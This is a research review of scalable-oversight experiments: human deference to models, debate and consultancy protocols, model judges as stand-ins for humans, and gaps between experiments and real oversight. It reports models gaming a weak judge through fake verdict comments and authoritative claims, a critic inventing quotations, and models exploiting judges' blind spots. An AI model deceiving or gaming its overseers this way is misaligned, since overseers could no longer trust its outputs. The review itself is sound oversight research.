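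Bowman and colleagues hired participants through Surge AI, a data-labeling company, which paid them at least $20 an hour with no bonus for right answers. One group answered questions from MMLU, a set of four-choice questions taken largely from practice exams for high school, university and the professions. The other group had five minutes to answer each QuALITY question about a story that would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it.

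The table shows the results for the four people left in each group after the exclusions described earlier.

| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people using the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts or untimed readers | 90.0% | 93.5% |

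People using the model did about 10 points better than the model at its best, and far better than they did alone. This is unusual. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's review of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Participants thought that questioning the model helped. On MMLU, they asked it for facts and definitions before showing it the question, or asked separately whether each answer was true or false, with a reset in between. On QuALITY, they asked the model for a quotation and searched the story for it.

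One published conversation shows how this questioning can fail. A participant wanted to know which style of leadership had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by Kurt Lewin and colleagues. The participant first asked about the experiment in general, then reset the chat and asked whether the answer was laissez-faire leadership, then reset it again and asked about authoritarian leadership. The model rejected both and favored a democratic or participative style. The participant chose "democratic", but the right answer was "authoritarian". The resets didn't help, because the model made much the same mistake each time.

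### Shorter conversations, better answers

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and compared the conversations that led to right and wrong answers. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They were most accurate when they sent no messages and did worse on questions where they reset the conversation. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern, with 3.6 messages for right answers and 5.8 for wrong ones.

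This is consistent with participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers on the rest. The pattern did not appear on QuALITY, where participants sent 4.5 messages on average whether they ended up right or wrong, and the replication found no significant difference either. That strategy would have helped little on QuALITY because participants could not already know what happened in an obscure story, though they could check the model's claims against the text.

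The message counts are only indirect evidence of deference. Hard questions lead to longer conversations and more mistakes even when a judge checks carefully. The original MMLU transcripts came from just four people, and the statistical tests did not correct for repeated answers from the same person. Someone who sends about five messages per question is also doing more than asking once and accepting the reply. Recchia and colleagues conclude only that the habit may explain some of the improvement.

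### How deference can beat both the judge and the model

Simple arithmetic shows that the habit could explain most of the improvement on MMLU. Suppose a judge knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and accepts the model's answer on the rest. If the model is right on a share *m* of those, then

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)*m*

With *k* = 0.4 and *m* = 0.65, the judge scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 79% with the model's help. The judge alone would score 55% by guessing among four answers on the unfamiliar questions, and the model alone would score 65% if it is equally accurate on the questions the judge knows. The combination beats both without any checking, because the judge knows the answers to some questions the model gets wrong.

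The formula closely predicts the real MMLU result. People who scored 57.2% alone would have known about 43% of the answers if they guessed the rest. Accepting the model's direct answers on the other 57% would have given them a score of 75.6%, and they actually scored 75.4%. The match is partly luck, since using the model's best score instead gives a prediction of 80%. But it shows that people could do this well without any skill at evaluating the model's arguments.

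The benefit shrinks as the model improves. The table follows the same judge through 1,000 questions with two models.

| | Model right 65% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of judge and model together | 79% | 97% |
| Gain over the model alone | 14 points | 2 points |
| Wrong answers from the model | 350 | 50 |
| Corrected from the judge's own knowledge | 140 | 20 |
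| Accepted by the judge | 210 | 30 |

The judge still accepts 60% of the model's errors, even though the 97% looks excellent. All of the accepted errors are on questions the judge could not have answered, the ones oversight is supposed to help with. A still better model might know everything the judge knows, in which case the judge would add nothing and accept every error.

The table also optimistically assumes that the judge's knowledge is unrelated to the model's. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with people from Prolific on 952 questions about science, long texts, facts and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the majority answer of up to three people was right on 49.9%. If their errors had been unrelated, the people would have been right and the model wrong on about 16% of the questions.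 The actual figure was 8.9%, because many questions were hard for both.

Even that 8.9% was hard to use. Xu and colleagues tried several confidence-based rules for choosing between the human and AI answers, and the best improved on the model's accuracy by only 0.4 points. On the deception questions, the model's confidence did not predict whether its answer was right.

### Crowdworkers questioning a model on unfamiliar subjects

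To make the habit less useful, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few people know, such as surgery and Lojban. Without help, their 192 Prolific participants answered 55% of the two-choice questions correctly, only slightly better than guessing.

Each participant then discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which had answered three of them correctly when asked directly. The instructions said the model was usually but not always right, and explained the questioning strategies from the earlier sandwiching experiment. Participants could not use the web. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before the discussion.

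Participants were right 69% of the time without the opposing arguments and 73% with them, compared with 75% for the model. The two groups together averaged 71%, significantly below the model. Talking to the model helped participants a great deal, but they would have done even better by accepting all its original answers.

According to the published figures, the model was wrong on one question for each participant, or 192 cases in all, and participants got 72 of these right. In the other 576 cases, the model was right but participants got about 100 wrong. They therefore lost more right answers by questioning the model than they gained.

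In 40 of the 72 successes, participants drew out contradictions or worked out the answer from what they had learned, so they caught about one in five of the model's original errors by checking. In another 20, the model itself gave arguments for the right answer during the conversation. The other 12 involved slips, outside knowledge or conversations that produced nothing useful.

Reading arguments for both sides improved accuracy when the model was wrong and did not clearly reduce it when the model was right. This is encouraging for debate, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance and the overall difference between the two groups was not significant. Telling participants about a possible £6 bonus made no measurable difference, but the bonus depended on whether another model later improved by imitating their strategy, so it gave them little reason to work harder.

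### Freelancers with 20 minutes of research per question

The Prolific participants typically spent seven minutes on a question and had nothing to check the model against. The 106 Upwork freelancers in the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues had about 20 minutes per question and could use the web freely, but not chatbots. They recorded their screens and earned at least $840 for 48 questions on the same subjects. The last 39 also received $15 for each correct answer and could take longer, though few did.

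For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, which made this a test of open consultancy. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

Participants given the list of research questions were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that was not significant. Accepting every answer without research would have scored 75%. Based on a rough calculation from the published figures, the list is unlikely to have raised average accuracy on the questions tested by more than about one percentage point.

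The list may even have hurt performance. Among the first 67 participants, those who received it did slightly but significantly worse, 72% against 74%. This difference disappeared among later participants, who had the bonus and revised instructions. The suggestions were not very good. For questions GPT-4 got wrong, subject experts thought only 39% of the suggestions would point a non-expert toward the right answer.

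A separate group of ten people, who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers, also averaged 73%. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main experiment. Scores in the main groups varied much less, with standard deviations of 4 and 6 points, compared with 12 for the ten. If participants relied heavily on the same answers, their scores would cluster like this around the model's own score, although ten people are too few for a firm comparison.

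### Why research increased confidence in wrong answers

Participants gave probabilities before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after their research. On average, research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. This also happened among participants with the $15 bonus.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports one's existing beliefs. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. The two can reinforce each other, since a judge who already trusts the machine's answer may look mainly for evidence that supports it and become more convinced.

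A wrong answer can rest on many true statements. In the footbridge example, someone told that rusty cables caused the closure could find many pages confirming that the cables had rusted, but none of them would show that the rust caused the closure.

Several participants who found no evidence against the model treated that as support for it. One, who had struggled to understand a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

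Some of this reasoning is sensible. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time and research exposes half of its errors without ever casting doubt on a right answer. Of 100 answers, 75 are right and 12.5 are wrong but unexposed, so a judge who finds nothing against an answer should be about 86% confident in it. But the judge should reject the wrong answers that research exposes, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 43%. If the research is useless, that average should stay at 75%. If it rises, the judges read too much into what they found, or what they found was misleading.

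The experiment can't fully separate these explanations. The questions that GPT-4 got wrong may be ones where easily found sources point to the wrong answer. Researchers could test this by having a larger group research the same questions without seeing the model's answer. If that group also became more confident in the wrong answers, the sources would be at least part of the cause.

### What better participants did not fix

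The Upwork experiment makes it harder to blame poor oversight on careless crowdworkers. Its participants did no better than the model, even though they had done well in a trial, stayed for weeks, and had time and sources to check the model. Of the 116 people, ten of whom worked without AI help, at least 88 had a university degree.

However, comparing the two experiments does not isolate the effect of recruiting better participants, because the freelancers also worked with a different model, read a fixed answer instead of having a conversation, and could search the web. More careful people might have done better than the Prolific participants on an identical task, but commitment, pay and 20 minutes of research did not make up for a lack of specialist knowledge.

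Recchia and colleagues caution that their null results apply to simple protocols and are only weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. They did not test multi-round debate, every question had only two possible answers, and expert judges might have been less prone to confirmation bias. The models were also from 2023. A current model would make fewer mistakes on such questions, but its mistakes might be harder for a lay judge to find.

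### Comparisons that can reveal deference

An oversight study needs to measure how accurate the model is on its own, using the same questions that the judges answer. Bowman and colleagues tested the model on the full question sets but each person on samples of 100 questions. The study should also prompt the model well. Step-by-step reasoning and worked examples raised the model's MMLU score from 57% to 66%, so comparing people's scores with its direct answers would have credited people with an improvement that better prompting could provide.

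Open consultancy is also an essential control. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, and judges are right 60% of the time after standard consultancy and 80% after debate. Debate appears to help by 20 points, but in open consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it would choose itself, judges could score 90% by accepting that answer. With standard consultancy alone, we would miss this, because judges who always defer to the consultant score only 50%.

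Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy from a leading model. Their version of open consultancy was easier to beat than the one Roger proposed in 2024, which trains the adviser to convince the evaluator.

A protocol that does worse than open consultancy may still be valuable. Judges can rely on deference only while the model is usually right and not trying to mislead them, but oversight also has to work when the model is often wrong or trying to mislead them. Standard consultancy is a better test of how judges cope with bad advice, so a study has reason to include both open and standard consultancy.

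Researchers also need to report results separately for when the model is right and when it is wrong. The first three rows of the table are invented, assuming two-choice questions and a model that is right 75% of the time. The last row is estimated from the Prolific experiment.

| Judge | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Difference | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 75% |
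| Checks, with some mistakes | 85% | 55% | 30 points | 75% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 50% |
| Prolific participants | about 82% | about 63% | about 20 points | 71% |

The judge who defers and the judge who checks have the same overall accuracy, but only the second can tell right answers from wrong ones. The Prolific participants could do this to some extent, even though they scored below the model. Accuracy on wrong answers alone doesn't show this ability either, because a judge who guesses at random would catch half of them.

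Xu and colleagues reported this kind of split for 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini was relatively unsure. Seeing the model's two most likely answers, with brief explanations, raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, which was not significant. Most of the improvement therefore came from adopting correct suggestions. The evidence is modest, because these gains amount to about eight more correct answers in the first group and four in the second. Participants also tended to favor the model's first suggestion even when the second was correct.

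Reliable results on how judges handle wrong answers require many different errors. The 106 freelancers gave more than 1,200 verdicts on wrong answers, but these covered only 12 questions. Adding only wrong answers would give participants reason to be suspicious, so researchers studying trust in a usually reliable model should also add correct answers and keep the proportion realistic.

A judge's own knowledge can still be mistaken for checking the model's answers. A judge who knows 40% of the answers and defers on the rest would accept every right answer but only 60% of the wrong ones, a difference of 40 points. If researchers record each judge's answer and confidence before any contact with the model, they can look separately at the questions the judge did not already know.

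Judges may also reject a wrong answer for a bad reason, such as a harmless oddity in its wording. Researchers can detect this by asking judges to name the flaw and comparing their explanations with an expert's. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) provides material for such tests in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, including worked solutions in which experts have marked or described the errors. Some of the programming examples contain an argument that is right about a program being faulty but wrong about what the fault is, so a judge who accepts it reaches the right verdict without finding the error.

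## Using language models in place of human judges

Measuring baselines, adding open consultancy and covering many different errors all increase the number of verdicts an experiment needs. Many researchers therefore use a language model as the judge, usually one weaker than the debaters. Carro and colleagues collected about 500 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from models. At the pace and pay of Khan and colleagues' annotators, 75,000 human verdicts would have taken over 11,000 hours and cost about $400,000.

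Models also give researchers more control over the experiment. The same model can answer a question alone, after a consultancy and after a debate, starting afresh each time, whereas a person would remember what they had already read. Researchers can also vary the capability gap by using judges that range from weak to strong. And if the verdicts are used to train another model, people can't judge fast enough. In the debate training by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the judge voted eight times on every attempted solution.

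When a language model stands in for human judges, researchers assume that a protocol helps both in roughly the same way. The model doesn't have to match people's accuracy for this to hold. Suppose people score 60% with consultancy and 70% with debate. A model that scores 80% and 90% is 20 points too high on both, but it correctly predicts that debate adds 10 points. A model that scores 65% on both is only 5 points off each time, but it would lead researchers to conclude that debate is no better than consultancy.

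### When the model is the real overseer

A language model is sometimes the intended judge rather than a proxy for a human one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues suggest that AI companies may naturally come to use each generation of models to judge the next during training. An experiment on that kind of oversight should use a model judge, and human judges would be the imperfect proxy.

Their study shows how such a judge can fail. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that did not change during training. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers. It declared problems flawed, used authoritative language, and inserted comments that imitated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from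 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer, but only with a limit on the length of the critic's objections. In early trials without this limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic also invented quotations. Letting the first model reply made the verdicts more reliable in that case.

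This is fairly direct evidence about AI systems supervising other AI systems. It is weaker evidence about people, who would probably notice a fake verdict in the middle of a solution but might fall for other tricks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and the model it supervised had similar designs and training data, unlike a person and a superhuman AI.

What counts as a good result also depends on whether the model is the real overseer or a stand-in for a person. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges the ages, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. After debates, the GPT-4o judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people. Higher accuracy is an advantage in an AI overseer, but a model meant to imitate human judges should also make the mistakes they make.

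### Nine tasks and four judge models

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran the main early study with model judges. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets and gave the judge two possible answers to each question. In three sets, only the debaters could see an article containing the answer. In five others, on subjects such as science, mathematics and logic, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The ninth included images that everyone could see.

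In the main experiments, the debaters and consultants were Gemini Pro 1.5. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, all far behind current models. Judges reached better verdicts with debate than with consultancy across the tasks, but consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant is wrong half the time. Debate compared less favorably with a judge answering alone.

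| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

When the article was hidden, debate helped all four judges, but reading the article themselves would have helped them more. Debate therefore conveyed only some of the missing information, as it did for human judges in the hidden-story experiments. When nothing was hidden, debate could offer little except better reasoning, and the evidence that it did so is weak, since one *p*-value of 0.037 among this many comparisons could easily be chance.

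Kenton, Siegel and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges for the questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so it was no weaker than the debaters. Without GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, which fall between them in ability, the study would have suggested that debate is harmful on these questions.

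In open consultancy, judges were about as convinced when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one, so training on their verdicts could have reinforced the consultant's mistakes. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, though they also rejected more of the right ones.

Extra rounds made no significant difference, and asking judges to reason step by step before deciding either had no effect or made them less accurate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspect that judging debates was unfamiliar to the models because their training had mostly involved answering questions directly. If so, these judges were like people who had skipped the practice sessions, and a model trained to judge debates might have benefited more.

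### Whether the judge checks the critic

A model's score on the task itself is a poor predictor of whether it will benefit from debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic, a copy of that model, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, with no critic.

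Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debaters | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate | Correct verdicts with independent checking, consultancy → debate |
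|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | 1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The Gemini and Claude pairs worked on logic problems and the others on programming, so the solving rates cannot be compared across the two groups. The gains in the last two rows were not statistically significant. The 14-point gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues simplified the judge's instructions.

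In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized what the critic said. Because both problems occurred in the same two pairs, the experiment cannot show which one mattered more. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule, but researchers can easily test both conditions before a larger study.

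Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. This agrees with the earlier results on extra rounds with model judges. It is weaker evidence about human debates, where judges used the later rounds to clear up their confusion.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* gives an extreme example of a judge that doesn't check. Two expert models gave different answers, exactly one of which was right, and then either debated or worked together to find and settle the source of their disagreement. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, averaged about 20% accuracy alone, 49.2% after debate and 62.1% after cooperation. Picking an expert at random would have given 50%, so on average the debates did not help these judges tell which expert was right.

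The cooperating experts nearly always agreed in the end, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the experts agreed on the correct answer. Human judges might be less compliant. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, Prolific participants rejected about 18% of a model's right answers and 37% of its wrong ones, although they were judging one model rather than two that agreed.

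The better protocol also depended on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, cooperation beat debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate won by 3.7 and 2.8 points with two stronger groups. These averages come from one pair of experts and a few judge models, so the reversal is uncertain. If it is real, a very weak model would be a misleading stand-in for a capable person.

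### Judges that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues gave people and models the same kinds of questions about little-known technologies. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, three other commercial models, and three small open models.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, all three debate groups combined | 48.5% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
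| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models in the table, only GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B showed statistically significant changes. The evidence for GPT-5.2 is weaker than its *p*-value of 0.044 suggests, because its roughly 200 verdicts covered only 100 questions, each judged twice with the arguments in a different order. The other two open models also became less accurate.

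Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people but not weaker AI models in most settings. However, the commercial models started 36 to 44 points above the people, probably because their training data contained the relevant facts. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the kind of judge from the effect of the size of the knowledge gap. GPT-5.2 gained 5.5 of a possible 15 points, or 37%, while people gained about 20% of the points available to them. By that measure, debate helped GPT-5.2 more than it helped people.

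A fairer comparison would use questions on which people and models start at the same level, such as questions about events after the models' training or about an unpublished document. Carro and colleagues instead tried to lower the models' starting accuracy by instructing them to hold a false general belief about each technology. The instruction did lower their accuracy, but debate rarely corrected the false belief. With the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before debate to 8% after, and GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, but only from 4% to 20%.

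Among the human participants, by contrast, 35% of those who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one. The difference may reflect the models' instructions, which told them to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false answer may have been following the first instruction. An assigned belief is therefore a doubtful proxy for a mistaken belief that a person actually holds. Carro and colleagues had already warned in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) that model judges may replicate people poorly where prior beliefs matter.

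Panels of models had a related weakness. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after a debate, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, partly because judges in the minority conformed to the majority. In mixed-model panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, but the judges also had different assigned personalities, so the mix of models may not have caused the improvement.

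### Differences that can change a result

Answers in the training data can also spoil a hidden-story experiment. Khan and colleagues checked for this by asking model judges the questions without the story. The judges scored 48%, about the same as guessing, which rules out simple recall of the answers. But a model that read the story in training may recognize it only when a debater quotes a passage, and a test without quotations would not detect this.

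Model judges may favor an answer because of its position. Khan and colleagues had them judge each debate twice, with the order of the debaters reversed the second time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that putting the answers in random order was enough to get an accurate average, with half as many judgments. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judge models and found that all eight sometimes changed their verdicts when the order was reversed, though the more accurate ones did so less often.

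Model judges also commonly favor longer arguments. Word limits help reduce this bias, but they can also prevent a debater from explaining a subtle error, so a limit chosen to reduce a model judge's bias may make the debate less useful to a careful human judge.

Models don't get tired, skim to finish sooner, or respond to pay the way people do, so they are a poor proxy for hurried raters, whose inattention is part of what a study of bulk labeling needs to measure. A model also has the same habits every time it judges, so thousands of its verdicts are more like thousands from one person than one each from thousands of people.

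A judge model may also be closely related to the debaters. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that model judges recognize and prefer their own writing, and that this preference may come from familiarity with the text. In a debate between two copies of one model, the preference should favor both sides about equally. Shared mistakes are harder to remove, because if the debaters and the judge all learned the same false claim in training, the debaters may not challenge it and the judge may not notice it. A human judge might notice it, but might also hold other false beliefs.

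### Testing people and models on the same items

Khan and colleagues gave people and models the same kinds of task, although apparently with different questions from the same collection.

| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate beat consultancy with both model and human judges, but its advantage was 22 points with models and only 10 with people. Most of this difference arose because consultancy helped people much more than it helped models. With Carro and colleagues' questions, even the ranking was uncertain, since Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after both protocols.

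A model can also match people's overall accuracy while differing greatly in which questions it gets right. Rahman and colleagues had models judge the same COVID-19 claims as their human participants. After debate, people were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o without an assigned personality 69.8%, but they gave the same verdict on only 67.9% of the claims. If their errors were independent, they would have agreed on about 58% (0.701 × 0.698 + 0.299 × 0.302). GPT-4o's verdicts were therefore a poor guide to which claims would mislead the participants.

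Giving GPT-4o the participants' personal details raised its agreement with their verdicts from 52.2% to 64.7% in consultancy, but not in debate, where agreement was 66.1%. A persona may therefore improve agreement in one protocol but not another, which could distort a comparison between them.

To interpret how often a model agrees with people, researchers need to know how often people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable behavior in AI systems, had six people and a model label the same responses. The model agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) took a similar approach to ratings of debate speeches. For each pair of human raters, it replaced one with a model and measured agreement on the same speeches.

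Many such studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For Rahman and colleagues' debates, this gives a kappa of roughly (0.679 − 0.58) ÷ 0.42, or 0.24. In *EUDAIMONIA*, kappa was 0.71 between the model and people and 0.76 between people. The tasks were too different to show which model is the better judge, but the results show how much closer to human verdicts a model can come.

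The best test of whether models can replace human judges in an oversight experiment would give both the same finished transcripts, with several people reading each one. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges could ask questions during the debate, so people and models may not have read the same arguments. The test should also include every protocol the researchers plan to compare, so they can check whether the difference between protocols is similar for human and model judges.

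Researchers should also measure a model's agreement with human judges separately on the transcripts that mislead people. Suppose most people reach the wrong verdict on 20 of 100 transcripts. A model that agrees with them on the other 80 and reaches the right verdict on all 20 has an agreement rate of 80%, but an experiment that used it as the judge would miss every human error the researchers are trying to find.

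A model that fails this test can still save work. Liu and colleagues used six models to screen debates before 369 people judged them, and based their conclusions on the human verdicts. Researchers can also use models to find confusing instructions or overly easy questions before paying human judges.

A model that passes validation as a stand-in for human judges may not remain a good one. If researchers train debaters to persuade it, the debaters will find arguments that persuade that model but may not persuade people. The mathematics judge in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' study was much more reliable at the start of training than later. People therefore need to judge a sample of debates from late in training, when the model's verdicts are most likely to have become misleading.

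## Testing whether results carry over to real oversight

An experiment with well-chosen judges, fair pay and strong controls can still mispredict how an AI company's overseers will perform, because their work differs from the experiment in other ways. Some of these differences make oversight look easier than it is, and others harder.

### How the work differs

In most experiments, the model is often wrong, but a real overseer may review mostly good work with an occasional serious error. Suppose an overseer catches 70% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If half the answers are bad, the overseer is right 80% of the time, and seven out of eight rejections are deserved. If only one answer in 1,000 is bad, someone who approved everything would be right 99.9% of the time. Among 100,000 such answers, the overseer would catch 70 of the 100 bad ones but also reject 9,990 good ones,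 so fewer than 1% of the rejections would be deserved.

The overseer would probably also catch fewer than 70% of the bad answers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns in its research agenda that human auditors may struggle to stay attentive when nearly everything they see is fine. Experiments with frequent errors therefore probably overstate how well real oversight would work.

Low stakes may have the opposite effect. A participant who judges badly loses a few dollars at most, while a real overseer may be preventing serious harm, so experiments could understate how hard overseers will try. The effect is probably small, since bonuses have barely improved accuracy. Real stakes can also worsen judgment if the overseer's employer is eager to release a product.

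An overseer who works with one model for months can learn its typical mistakes if they find out which of their verdicts were wrong. In that case, a one-hour experiment may understate how well real oversight would work. Without that feedback, months of apparently good work may only teach the overseer to trust the model, and a short experiment would overstate how well oversight would work.

### Whether AI tools help

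Real overseers will have AI tools that experimenters often withhold from judges. These tools could make oversight more successful than it is in experiments, but the wrong kind can make people worse at catching errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 Prolific raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was lying or an AI agent's plan was dangerous. They combined about three raters' answers to each question by vote.

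Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from the model Sonnet, in random order, each with a short reason. A third group worked with Gemini, which divided each task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about.

| Kind of help | Accuracy on all questions, alone → with help | Accuracy on questions the model got wrong, alone → with help |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
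| Tasks divided by Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Raters with a model's help did better on questions the model got right but corrected far fewer of its errors, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Without help, raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. With Sonnet's suggestions, this fell to about 7%. Raters working alone recognized 90% of dangerous plans, compared with 85% with Gemini's help and 81% with Sonnet's.

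Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. On one set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, only 11% of the raters who chose a suggestion chose the right one. The raters did not know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they were not following its ranking.

The evidence that the tools caused the decline is suggestive but not conclusive, because there is no record that Shi and colleagues assigned raters to the groups at random. They also found that leftover data from an earlier study had distorted the comparison on one set of questions. The unassisted group had about seven votes per question and the other groups about three, which made unassisted people look more accurate than they were. The researchers removed the extra votes before their final analysis.

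The type of AI tool probably matters. According to Shi and colleagues, Jain and colleagues found that people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results without its verdict. Real overseers may therefore do better than judges in experiments without AI tools if their tools help them find evidence, but worse if their tools suggest what to decide.

### Why average accuracy says little about a trained model

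A judge's errors can be random or systematic. Random errors, such as those caused by a moment's inattention, fall on different answers each time. Systematic errors recur whenever a particular kind of question or argument comes up.

Suppose two judges each review 1,000 false answers and mistakenly approve 50, so both are right 95% of the time. One judge's errors are random. The other approves the 50 answers that mistake correlation for causation and rejects the rest. Researchers then train a model to win each judge's approval.

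| Judge's errors | False answers approved before training | False answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 of 1,000 | About 50 of 1,000 |
| Systematic | 50 of 1,000 | Up to 1,000 of 1,000 |

The judge with random errors has no weakness for the model to learn, so true answers keep earning more approval than false ones. With the other judge, the model can learn to build every false answer around a correlation. That judge's accuracy on false answers can then fall from 95% to zero, even though the judge's habits have not changed.

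The average result of an ordinary experiment is a poor guide to how well judges can oversee a model that can seek out their blind spots. Of the differences between experiments and real oversight, the model's ability to do this probably leads experiments to overstate success the most. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators approved many more wrong answers after the model had trained on imitations of human judgment or on weak automatic tests, even though the evaluators' task had not changed.

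A claim such as "judges are wrong on at most 5% of questions" also depends on which questions it covers. Experimenters usually choose the questions, but trained debaters can steer a debate toward unusual ones that the judge nearly always gets wrong. Researchers can at least observe which questions the debaters bring up and test people on those. If no answer key exists, a larger team with more expertise and time could re-judge a sample, although it would miss any errors it shared with the original judges.

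Buhl and colleagues account for this problem in their safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. They propose comparing human verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics, and checking for known biases where the answers are unknown. They acknowledge that results from mathematics may not carry over to other fields and that people may have undiscovered biases.

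Experiments with people don't test the second step of their argument. Training needs far more verdicts than people can give, so a model that imitates human judges would give most of them. Even if the human judges are reliable, the model could have blind spots of its own or deliberately misrepresent their judgment.

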